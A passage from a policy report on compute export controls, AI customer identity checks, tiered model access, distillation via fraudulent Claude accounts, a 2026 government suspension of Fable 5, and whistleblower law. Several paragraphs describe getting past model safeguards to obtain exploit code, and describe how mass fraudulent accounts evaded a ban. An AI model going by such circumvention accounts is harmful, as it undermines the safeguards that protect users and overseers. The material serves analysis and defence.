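None of this matching works if the customer uses a different shell company for each order. Egan and Heim hoped that the new American ownership register would make shell companies less useful, but the Treasury has since exempted American companies from it. They also suggested that government investigators could look into some very large customers directly instead of relying on the providers' files, which is still practical because there are so few such customers.

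Resellers cause a similar problem even when nobody lies. A data centre operator may rent half its chips to a local cloud company, which rents them out by the hour to hundreds of customers. The operator knows the cloud company well but doesn't know the final users. The 2024 proposal and the November rule both tried to extend the checks to resellers, but each additional reseller is another company that may do them badly. The operator also has little incentive to discover that its best customer is reselling to someone it would have to drop.

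Finally, customers can move to a provider in a country with weaker rules. Heim and colleagues think their scheme would fail in the long run unless other governments joined it. The United States can delay that failure because so many data centres around the world want American chips, and the November rule applies wherever the chips go. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. It already requires licences to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the use, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. In return for this exemption, the American companies' suppliers must file monthly reports. This pressure weakens as Chinese chips improve, and friendly governments may resent having to ask Washington whom their own data centres can serve.

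### Megaspeed and the difference between having chips and using them

Chip diversion usually means secretly shipping restricted hardware to China, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* mentions another apparent failure of the controls, in which Nvidia's B300 chips turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom, a state-owned company. A data centre abroad can make smuggling unnecessary, because the chips can stay in the country named on the export papers while users in China access their computing power remotely.

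Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it had helped to provide restricted chips to China. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no sign of diversion. Even if Nvidia was right, counting the machines in a building shows only that nobody has removed them. An inspector would also need customer records to find out who was using them.

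On 29 October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with her and resigned on 12 November. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied it. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* carries a headline from its own reporting that links the relationship to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. The conclusion about Alice Huang is an intelligence assessment, not a court finding, and a close relationship does not prove that anyone at Nvidia knowingly broke the rules.

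Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the November rule the first policy response to the scandal. The rule addresses part of the problem, because a seller in Nvidia's position must now obtain evidence of who uses a data centre's chips. But the seller still decides whether the evidence is good enough, and it earns billions from accepting it. If the allegations are true, the failure at Megaspeed had more to do with the supplier having little reason to doubt a valuable customer than with missing paperwork.

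Nvidia's standard was also much looser than the new rule. Earlier in November, Nvidia told data centre operators that at least 51% of their business had to come from companies outside China, according to Tom's Hardware. An operator with 100,000 H100s could meet that condition and still rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, about 65 times the BIS threshold.

### Do compute thresholds still find the right developers?

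All these schemes assume that the most capable models take the most computing to train. Better algorithms weaken that link over time, as Egan and Heim acknowledged.

This weakens a rule that applies to each model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as the 2023 order did. A developer that matched the leading models with slightly less computing would fall outside the rule without hiding anything.

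Egan and Heim's scheme would do better, partly because its threshold, GPT-4's level, is about a fifth of 10^26 operations, and partly because it counts all the computing a customer uses. They estimate that developing a model, including trials and corrections, can take two to four times as much computing as the final training run. Suppose a developer releases five models in a year, each trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, and uses three times that amount in total for each. No final training run reaches 10^26, but the customer's account shows 1.2 × 10^27, which a provider would be very unlikely to miss.

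Developers who follow the leading companies are harder cases. Once a leading company has shown that something is possible, others can often repeat it with less computing, and they may be less careful or less well known. If the computing needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations would take only about 1.2 × 10^24 four years later. A company could then train that model in about seven weeks with 758 H100s running at 40% of peak speed, and 758 is the smallest number of H100s that crosses the BIS threshold.

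The regular reviews that Egan and Heim proposed would let the government lower the threshold, but gradually lowering it would undo the scheme's appeal, which was that it covered so few customers. At the same assumed rate of progress, a threshold of 2 × 10^25 operations set in 2023 would have to fall to about 7 × 10^23 by 2026 to catch models of the same ability. That is about half a million H100-hours, or roughly $1 million at $2 an hour. Drug companies, film studios and universities can easily spend that much, and a provider that had to investigate all of them would start to face false alarms as banks do.

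## Can AI companies tell who is using their models?

Companies that sell access to AI models have too many customers to investigate each one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2025 that some 800 million people used its systems, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Many of them pay nothing, so a check that cost even a dollar per person would be expensive. Most people therefore use AI models without proving who they are. Companies ask for identification mainly when a customer wants a riskier capability or an account looks suspicious.

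AI companies have one advantage over banks and cloud providers because customers' requests usually reach them as readable text. They can often see what a customer is trying to do as well as how much the customer uses.

### Passports, selfies and tax numbers

In April 2025, OpenAI began checking organisations that use its API. To unlock the company's advanced models, someone at the organisation had to show a government ID from a supported country.

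The checks have since broadened. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may now verify the business, the individual or both. A business gives its legal name, address and tax or registration number, and describes what it does or how it plans to use OpenAI's products. OpenAI may compare these details with official records and ask for proof that the applicant can act for the business. An individual photographs a physical ID and may also have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation.

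This looks like the first stage of a bank's customer due diligence, but OpenAI's published list doesn't mention beneficial owners. The company's "compliance or risk screening" may cover them. If it doesn't, a front company with genuine registration papers and one cooperative employee could probably pass.

Anthropic introduced identity checks for its chatbot, Claude, in April 2026. It was the first major chatbot company to ask for government ID and selfies, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026). Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that users need a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes a live selfie. Persona, an identity-checking company that OpenAI also uses, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal,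 but doesn't keep its own copies or train models on them.

According to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*, a spokesperson said Claude's identity check applied to a small number of cases that showed signs of fraud or abuse. A new privacy policy followed on 8 July. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that the policy lets Anthropic ask for an ID scan, a selfie and a template of the user's face. The company described this as a way for people with flagged accounts to appeal instead of losing access.

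### Fewer refusals for verified users

OpenAI also uses identity to decide what its models will do for a user. In February 2026 it started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for people who defend computer systems. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code. The request would look the same whether it came from a programmer who wants to fix them or an intruder who wants to exploit them. With only the request to go on, the model could not refuse the intruder without also obstructing the programmer.

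Individuals can join OpenAI's cyber defence programme by verifying their identity online, and companies apply through an OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In April OpenAI announced it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) names KYC and identity verification as objective criteria that would help the company avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets access.

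OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access the programme had by May. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group of vetted defenders responsible for critical infrastructure could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for work such as penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to try to break into its systems.

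OpenAI illustrates the differences with a publicly known flaw in some web software. When a user asks for a working demonstration of the flaw, the open version declines and offers safer help, while the verified version writes the demonstration. When the user asks to try it on a live target, the verified version also declines, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber complies. OpenAI did not expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, because it had mainly trained the model to refuse less. To prevent misuse of GPT-5.5-Cyber, the company therefore relies more on vetting and monitoring, and less on refusals, than it does for the other versions.

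OpenAI says it has taken a similar approach to biology, giving selected American and allied government partners access to its GPT-Rosalind model.

In June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model for different users. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity programme.

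Accounts with special access are worth stealing. Since 1 September 2026, individual members of OpenAI's programme have had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a secret code held on a physical device such as a small USB key. An attacker can't trick the owner into typing it into a fake website. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, members who don't comply return to standard ChatGPT access. The ID check connects the account to a person once, and the passkey makes it more likely that the same person is using it months later. The passkey does little to stop a member from lending the key to someone else or misusing the access.

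### Twenty-four thousand false accounts

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. In February 2026 it announced that three Chinese AI laboratories had been using Claude anyway, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts with more than 16 million exchanges between them. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

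Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that some AI laboratories used Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. They bought access from services that resell it through large networks of accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

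Most individual requests in the campaigns would not have looked suspicious. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as a data analyst and explain its reasoning. The campaigns were recognizable because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Banks have the same difficulty detecting structuring, in which customers split a large cash transaction into smaller ones to avoid reporting requirements.

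To work out who was behind the accounts, Anthropic then compared internet addresses, technical details attached to the requests and the infrastructure the accounts used. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and details in the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. In MiniMax's case, the timing also fitted the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

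These are reasonably strong clues, particularly the links to individual employees, and Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and its post describes the evidence without including the underlying records. It also used the case to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported. Just Security reports that OpenAI described a similar pattern to a U.S. House committee, which partly corroborates the claim about DeepSeek.

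People also disagree about how bad the conduct was. Fortune (2026) reported a dispute over the line between theft and standard industry practice, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers routinely distil their own models. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the American government wants to keep access to advanced AI aligned with American interests. Using false accounts to get around a ban is harder to defend than distillation itself. It also matters more for customer checks, because it let customers whom Anthropic had tried to exclude use Claude on a very large scale.

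A larger campaign followed. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Anthropic sent US senators a letter on 10 June alleging that operators linked to Qwen, the AI laboratory of the Chinese company Alibaba, had used Claude between 22 April and 5 June. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a programmer could easily exceed, so a limit on each account's use would have caught little.

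The second campaign began after Anthropic introduced ID checks, but the checks applied to too few users for this to be much of a test of them. After the first campaigns, Anthropic had also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudulent accounts had used most.

Checking every user's identity would have made the campaigns more expensive. If each usable identity cost $50, for example, 25,000 accounts would cost $1.25 million, and the operators would have to pay again for every account Anthropic banned. That price might deter a small criminal group, but a company of Alibaba's size could afford it, although hiding so many purchases would be harder.

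Osmonbekov (2026) reports that current export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation, so export law offers little help. A Chinese laboratory may need an American licence to use a large number of rented chips abroad, but no equivalent rule stops it from training on the outputs of a model that runs on such chips.

### Identity and intent

Even a perfect identity check would establish only who the customer is. If the organisers of a propaganda campaign set up a front research centre abroad and hired local staff who didn't know its purpose, an ID check on those employees would find real people with valid documents. Checking who funded the centre might be more useful, but it would take much longer.

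Vetting a customer's work gives somewhat better evidence of intent than checking a passport does. A security firm with paying clients has an obvious reason to test software for flaws and a reputation to lose if it abuses its access. But a dishonest employee of that firm would pass the same checks.

To learn about intent, a company has to look at what customers do. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes automated classifiers that examine an answer while the model is writing it. If one detects a possible violation in a high-risk area, the system can pause while a larger model reviews the conversation, and it withholds the answer if the larger model classifies it as a violation. Flagged activity can also lead to a review of the whole account. A month of questions may show whether the user is fixing one company's systems or looking for ways into many, even when a single question about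 a software flaw is ambiguous.

Monitoring also exposed the distillation campaigns. Anthropic linked them to named laboratories even though the accounts were fraudulent, so it didn't need genuine identity documents to find out who was responsible. Verified identity is more useful afterwards, when the company wants to keep a banned customer out or the police want to find someone.

But companies can't monitor everything. Some business customers have agreements under which OpenAI keeps none of their data, and others reach its models through another company's platform, where OpenAI may know less about who is using them and why. OpenAI therefore warns that it may limit access to its most permissive models in such cases. For Fable 5, Anthropic required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government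 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that this requirement carried real costs with customers.

### Privacy, breaches and exclusion

Supporters of identity checks can argue that the alternative is to give everyone the same restricted model. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's safeguards to block many requests that were probably harmless, and users complained. A company that knows which users are professional defenders can relax those limits only for them. Traceability may also deter people who would misuse a model anonymously, although none of the companies has published evidence of how much.

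The privacy objection is stronger for AI than for most online services, because people ask chatbots about their health, legal troubles and politics. Once a company has checked a passport, it can connect those conversations to a legal name. Anthropic promises not to share identity data for marketing, but will disclose it in response to valid legal demands. If the company has also kept the conversations, a government could presumably ask for both. Monitoring intrudes on privacy even without identification, and combining them is considerably more intrusive than either alone.

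Users also have to trust the company that holds the documents, because they can't change their face after a data theft the way they could change a password. In February 2026 the messaging platform Discord announced a test of Persona's age checks, and users objected that Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the surveillance company Palantir, had invested in Persona. Security researchers then found part of Persona's code exposed on servers authorised for US government use. Persona fixed the problem, denied working with the federal immigration and homeland security agencies, and called some of the users' concerns conspiracies. Discord apologised for not explaining the test and dropped Persona. The exposure that Biometric Update describes involved code, not users' documents, so it is a reason to worry about Persona's security but not evidence that anyone's passport leaked.

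Some honest people will fail the checks. OpenAI won't manually override a result or explain a decision further, and it offers a retry or appeal only in some cases. On its developer forum, a user called ryanlldridge described being rejected, apparently for submitting a screen capture instead of a photograph of the physical ID, and then finding that the organisation could not apply again. One forum post can't show how common this is, but wrongful rejections do more harm when applicants can't try again. Anthropic's users can make several attempts and then contact the company.

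For now, the harm is limited because people who fail OpenAI's check keep the access they already have. It will grow if companies require checks for more of their products, and there are already signs of this. OpenAI's 2025 check unlocked advanced models, while the current one can apply to products, features and programmes, including a business check for advertisers. Anthropic's spokesperson referred to suspected fraud and abuse, but according to the company's help page, checks can also be part of routine "platform integrity" work. Banks' duties similarly expanded from recording cash transactions to finding terrorists.

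### The directive of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 the American government tried to restrict access to two AI models by nationality, and no company had a system that could do this quickly. Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to National Law Review, this was the first known use of American export controls against a particular AI model.

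Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Anthropic already had an ID check, but it could not have solved the problem over a weekend. The check accepts driving licences, which many countries issue to foreign residents. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of millions of people were affected. If 100 million of them had tried to verify themselves and 1% had failed because of a blurry photograph or an expired card, a million would have needed a second attempt or a human review.

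Users of business accounts were even harder to identify. A company may build Claude into its own software and let thousands of employees use it through one account, so Anthropic sees the company but not the person typing. National Law Review pointed out that a foreign employee's use could count as an export even in an American office, and even if the software sent the request automatically.

The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that the finding was minor because, in its tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including some from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same exploit code. If so, barring foreigners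 from Fable 5 protected very little. But the letter gave no details of the national security concern, so the public has mostly heard Anthropic's side.

The dispute ended in stages. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms in ordinary programming. It also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and faster warnings about serious attempts to bypass safeguards.

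None of these steps established anyone's nationality. The government first restricted who could use Fable 5, then accepted a change in what the model would do for any user. This was more practical for a model with hundreds of millions of users. Nationality was also a poor measure of risk, since restricting access by nationality excluded allied defenders and Anthropic's own researchers but would have allowed access to an American criminal.

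### The customer list for GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models only to a small group of trusted partners. The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners had access through Amazon's cloud. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that the government approved the first customers, whereas OpenAI says that it shared names and the government gave feedback.

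An executive order of 2 June had told agencies to design a voluntary system in which companies would give the government early access to powerful models, for up to 30 days before a wider release. That system didn't exist yet, so OpenAI and the government improvised. OpenAI agreed because it thought this was the quickest route to a general release, but said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. The arrangement lasted 13 days. OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*.

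A short delay for a model with new hacking abilities is easy to defend, because officials could examine each of the 20 customers closely and defenders had time to fix flaws before attackers could use the model to find them. The objections are mostly about the lack of rules. Roytburg and Nolan report that critics worry an informal system has no published criteria and no appeal, so the government could favour some companies and shut out others. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime". Export officials, by contrast, publish the names on the Entity List and accept licence applications from sellers.

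*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access but asks who sets the tiers and what recourse excluded users have. It adds that a company negotiating alone has little power to refuse a request, particularly because trusted-partner status can bring government contracts. "Voluntary" may therefore mean little, especially two weeks after the government forced a competitor to withdraw its best models.

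RUSI contrasts this with the European Union, whose AI Act sets out in public when officials may demand access to a model. The comparison is only partial because those powers cover testing models, not choosing their customers. Still, a published procedure could cover customer lists too, with stated grounds for refusal, a deadline and an appeal. It would not fully reassure foreign governments, whose citizens lost Fable 5 overnight through no fault of their own. RUSI expects such episodes to push other countries towards models that people can download and run without an account, including Chinese ones.

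## How does a whistleblower channel work?

A whistleblower channel should pass a suspicion, like the one TD Bank's staff shared among themselves, to somebody who can act on it, without ruining the person who reports it.

Suppose Nina is an engineer at Halden, a fictional company that sells patient monitors to hospitals and is publicly traded in the United States. She opens a test log and finds that someone has changed 11 failed alarm tests to passes.

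### From the test log to an answer

If Nina works in Halden's Dublin office, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) sets the timetable for handling her report. A directive binds governments, which then write it into national law. This one requires companies with 50 or more workers to have an internal channel, which they can run themselves or pay another firm to run. If Nina reports on 1 March, Halden must acknowledge the report by 8 March.

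Someone then has to triage the report by deciding how urgent it is, which rule Halden may have broken and who must stay away from the case. Nina's manager should not see the report if he supervised the tests. If a monitor could fail tonight, Halden should stop shipping now, even if it doesn't yet know who changed the log.

The directive requires an impartial person or department to follow up. A competent investigator would copy the original log before anyone could alter it, compare it with the raw data from the machines and interview the people who had access. The explanation may be innocent. For example, a faulty sensor could have spoiled the first tests, and the engineers could have repeated them properly.

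By 8 June, Halden must tell Nina what it has done or plans to do, and why. It doesn't have to finish by then, so "we are still investigating" could meet the deadline. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, Ganz and Koch (2026) recommend monthly updates. They think people stay silent mainly because they expect nothing to happen. The directive requires public authorities, but not companies, to tell the reporter the final result of an investigation, which might be a recall, a dismissal or a closed file.

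### Employers, regulators, legislators and the press

Halden can fix the monitors faster than anyone else, because it has the engineers and the test data. But an internal report also alerts the company, and is nearly useless if senior managers ordered the changes. Ganz and Koch therefore want the board to govern the channel, independently of executives and the legal team.

A regulator can demand documents, impose fines and sometimes order a recall, but it is usually slower. Under the European Union directive, it has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases, and it may deal with serious breaches first when it has many reports. If Nina picks the wrong authority, that authority must pass her report to the right one. She would probably have to pay a lawyer and risk Halden guessing who complained.

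Legislators can hold hearings and change a law that turns out to be too weak, but they can't fine Halden themselves. A hearing would also bring Nina publicity, which she may not want. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2011), which regulates American financial markets, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report certain kinds of fraud to a member of Congress, a federal agency or a supervisor.

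Journalists can't compel anyone to produce a document, but they can make a company's problem hard to ignore, as they did with Theranos. They are the riskiest people for Nina to tell. In the EU, she keeps her protection if she first reported to an authority and it didn't take appropriate action in time. She also keeps it if she goes public without reporting first, as long as she reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach.

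In 2015, the US Supreme Court ruled for a federal air marshal who had told a reporter about planned cuts to flight security, so Ganz and Koch go too far when they call protection for public disclosure unprecedented in the United States. But an employee of a private company would be unwise to count on such protection.

### Confidential and anonymous reports

A confidential reporter gives her name to the people who handle the report, and they keep it secret. An anonymous reporter gives no name.

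EU authorities may reveal a whistleblower's identity if the law requires it for an investigation or a trial, for instance so that an accused colleague can defend himself. They should normally warn the whistleblower first. Each EU country decides whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. Anonymous whistleblowers who are later identified have the same protection as those who gave their names.

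An anonymous letter is hard to investigate because nobody can ask the writer for details, such as which log she meant. Many reporting systems solve this with a numbered mailbox. The whistleblower submits her report through a website, which gives her a random case number and a password. The investigator leaves questions in the mailbox, and she logs in later to answer them. The investigator knows her only by the case number, provided the system doesn't record her internet address. If she loses the password, she can't continue the conversation, because nobody knows where to send a new one. A lawyer can also pass messages between them without revealing who she is.

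The contents of a report can still identify its author. If only three people could open the test log, Halden's managers have at least a one in three chance of guessing who wrote the report, and a better chance if Nina had already complained to colleagues.

### Protection, payment and private lawsuits

The European Union directive protects whistleblowers but offers them no reward. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer for a report. It forbids retaliation, including dismissal, bad references, industry blacklists and psychiatric referrals. The directive applies only to breaches of EU law in listed areas, including product safety, public health, nuclear safety and money laundering, though governments can extend it.

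The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers through a reward programme that Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Under the U.S. Code, a whistleblower must volunteer original information that leads to a successful SEC case with penalties of more than $1 million. The SEC then pays between 10% and 30% of the money it collects, shared among all the whistleblowers in the case. Whistleblowers who report anonymously can claim an award only through a lawyer, and must reveal their identity before the SEC pays them.

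The share depends on how useful the information was and how much the whistleblower helped. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency normally pays the full 30% if that amounts to $5 million or less and the whistleblower did nothing to reduce the award, such as delaying unreasonably or taking part in the misconduct. One whistleblower saved investigators considerable time in 2025 but received no payment because the SEC had not collected any money by the time it decided the award.

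Halden's American office also sells monitors to military hospitals, so Nina could use the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government. The U.S. Code requires her to file the suit in secret and give the government her evidence. The government has at least 60 days to decide whether to take over the case, and often gets extensions. If it takes over and wins, she normally receives 15% to 25% of the proceeds. If it declines, she can continue alone and receive 25% to 30% if she wins, but she may have to pay Halden's legal costs if the court finds her claim clearly frivolous.

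Suppose the fraud cost the government $4 million. The Act allows triple damages, or $12 million, so Nina would receive between $1.8 million and $3 million if the government ran the case, and up to $3.6 million if she ran it herself. Someone who repeats what is already in the news usually gets much less or has no case.

The government can also end the suit against the whistleblower's wishes. *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Willett, 2026) describes how this happened to Brook Jackson, who had worked for a contractor on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial and alleged that the companies had used fraudulent data. The government first let Jackson proceed alone but later intervened to have her suit dismissed, arguing that it lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden its agencies. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 2026.

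Some judges doubt that the Constitution lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf. In September 2026 another appeals court rejected one constitutional challenge to these suits, holding that the plaintiffs are not officers whom the president must appoint. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026), every appeals court to rule on the question has upheld the suits. But two other constitutional objections remain undecided in that case, and three Supreme Court justices have shown interest in the issue.

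### Proving retaliation

Employers rarely say they are dismissing someone for reporting. Under the False Claims Act, Willett explains, an employee who claims retaliation must show that she did something the Act protects, that her employer knew about it, and that her employer punished her because of it.

Jackson's retaliation claim also failed. She repeatedly told her supervisors about breaches of the clinical trial's protocol and of regulations, then contacted the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines. Her employer dismissed her the same day for not being a "good fit". The trial court found that she had not adequately alleged either a protected act or her employer's knowledge of one, and the appeals court agreed that her claim failed. The Act protects efforts to stop false claims for government money, and a complaint about how a clinical trial is run may not count as such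 an effort. The need to prove knowledge is also a problem for anonymous reporters, who have to show that their employer had identified them.

Ganz and Koch recommend a two-step test that makes causation easier to prove. The employee first shows that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway. They also recommend a presumption of retaliation if the punishment comes within 90 days of the report, as in California.

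The EU test is easier still for the employee. Nina would need to show that she reported and then suffered harm. The court would presume that the harm was retaliation, and Halden would have to prove that it had good grounds for its actions.

In EU countries, a whistleblower who sues over retaliation can ask a court for temporary relief while the case continues, and she must receive full compensation if she wins. Under both American reward laws, a successful suit can get her job back, double her lost pay with interest, and her legal costs. She has three years to sue under the False Claims Act. Under the securities law, she generally has six years from the retaliation, or three from when she learned the relevant facts.

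### What reporting would cost Nina

Suppose Nina works in the American office and is considering reporting Halden to the SEC for telling investors that its monitors had passed their tests. She thinks there is a 40% chance that reporting will end her career in the industry, which would cost her $80,000 a year for ten years, or $800,000. If Halden dismisses her, she will sue, with a 30% chance of winning after two years. She wouldn't go back, so if she won she would receive double back pay, or 2 × $160,000 = $320,000. Her expected loss is 0.4 × ($800,000 − 0.3 × $320,000), or about $282,000.

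She also thinks there is a 5% chance that the SEC will collect $10 million from Halden and pay her 30% of it. The expected award is 0.05 × $3 million = $150,000. On these numbers, reporting costs her about $132,000 on average.

Five per cent may be optimistic. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in its 2025 financial year, some 12,000 of them from two people, and made awards to 48 individuals. Excluding those two people's tips, that is roughly one award for every 300 tips. The comparison is crude, because the awards were for tips from earlier years and an engineer with a test log has better evidence than most people who write to the SEC.

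Here is how various changes would affect her decision:

| Change | Expected loss | Expected award | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $282,000 | $150,000 | −$132,000 |
| Minimum penalty for an award falls to $500,000 | $282,000 | $150,000 | −$132,000 |
| Maximum award rises to 40% | $282,000 | $200,000 | −$82,000 |
| Easier proof doubles her chance of winning to 60% | $243,000 | $150,000 | −$93,000 |
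| Courts compensate the full $800,000 | $224,000 | $150,000 | −$74,000 |
| Easier proof and full compensation | $128,000 | $150,000 | +$22,000 |
| Better secrecy cuts the career risk to 15% | $106,000 | $150,000 | +$44,000 |
| More investigators double the chance of an award | $282,000 | $300,000 | +$18,000 |

Lowering the minimum penalty doesn't help Nina, because her case is already well above it. A bigger percentage, easier proof and full compensation each help, but none is enough alone. Keeping her name secret works best because it prevents the loss, whereas a court can only repay some of it years later.

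The size of the case matters even more. If the SEC could collect $100 million from Halden, even the minimum award of 10% would have an expected value of $500,000, and Nina should report under the present law. If the danger she found would lead to no fine, she could expect no award, whatever the percentage. Full compensation would then reduce her expected loss but could not turn it into a gain. She might still report because patients could die, but that would depend on her conscience.

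Highly paid employees can lose far more. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures in which median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. They think courts would probably count lost equity, but want this written explicitly into the law.

### Must the employer hear first?

When the SEC wrote its whistleblower rules in 2011, many commenters wanted the agency to pay only people who had first reported internally. Their best argument was that a company can correct a problem or misunderstanding early. Halden, for example, could stop shipments the same afternoon, while SEC staff would first have to learn how alarm tests work.

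The best reply is that an internal report may also warn the culprits, who can destroy evidence or get rid of Nina. The SEC added that some people would report to it directly for a reward, but would tell nobody if they had to go to their employer first.

The SEC encourages internal reports without requiring them. If Nina tells Halden first and the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her as having reported on the date she told Halden, so a whistleblower who goes to the SEC in the meantime doesn't count as earlier. If Halden investigates and passes its findings to the SEC, she gets credit for those too. This seems better than a requirement, because a company that wants to hear about problems before the SEC does has to run a channel that its employees trust. The EU similarly encourages internal reporting where it would work and the reporter sees no risk of retaliation.

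However, the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) explains that people who report only internally have to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley, which doesn't offer double back pay and requires them to go through an administrative process before suing. If Halden dismissed Nina on day 30 of her 120 days, she could still claim an award but would have only the weaker Sarbanes-Oxley protection. She would be safer reporting to Halden and the SEC on the same day, which would also preserve her credit for Halden's findings.

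About 80% of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards in 2016 had reported internally first, so rewards don't stop everyone from reporting to their employer.

### Does money attract bad reports?

Crowell & Moring's *The New Bounty Hunters* predicted that the rewards would prompt more insiders to report, whether or not their claims had merit. Someone who stands to gain may exaggerate, or delay reporting a fraud until it has grown enough to bring a larger penalty. Defence lawyers can also tell a jury that the main witness expects to be paid.

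The best argument for payment is that Nina's motives don't affect whether the log is genuine, and without an award she has a strong financial reason to keep quiet. The SEC pays only for successful cases and gives nothing to people who knowingly lie to it. In 2025 it cut eight awards for unreasonable delay in reporting and barred five people from the programme for repeated frivolous claims. These rules deal fairly well with greed, but staff still have to read weak tips, which take little effort to send.

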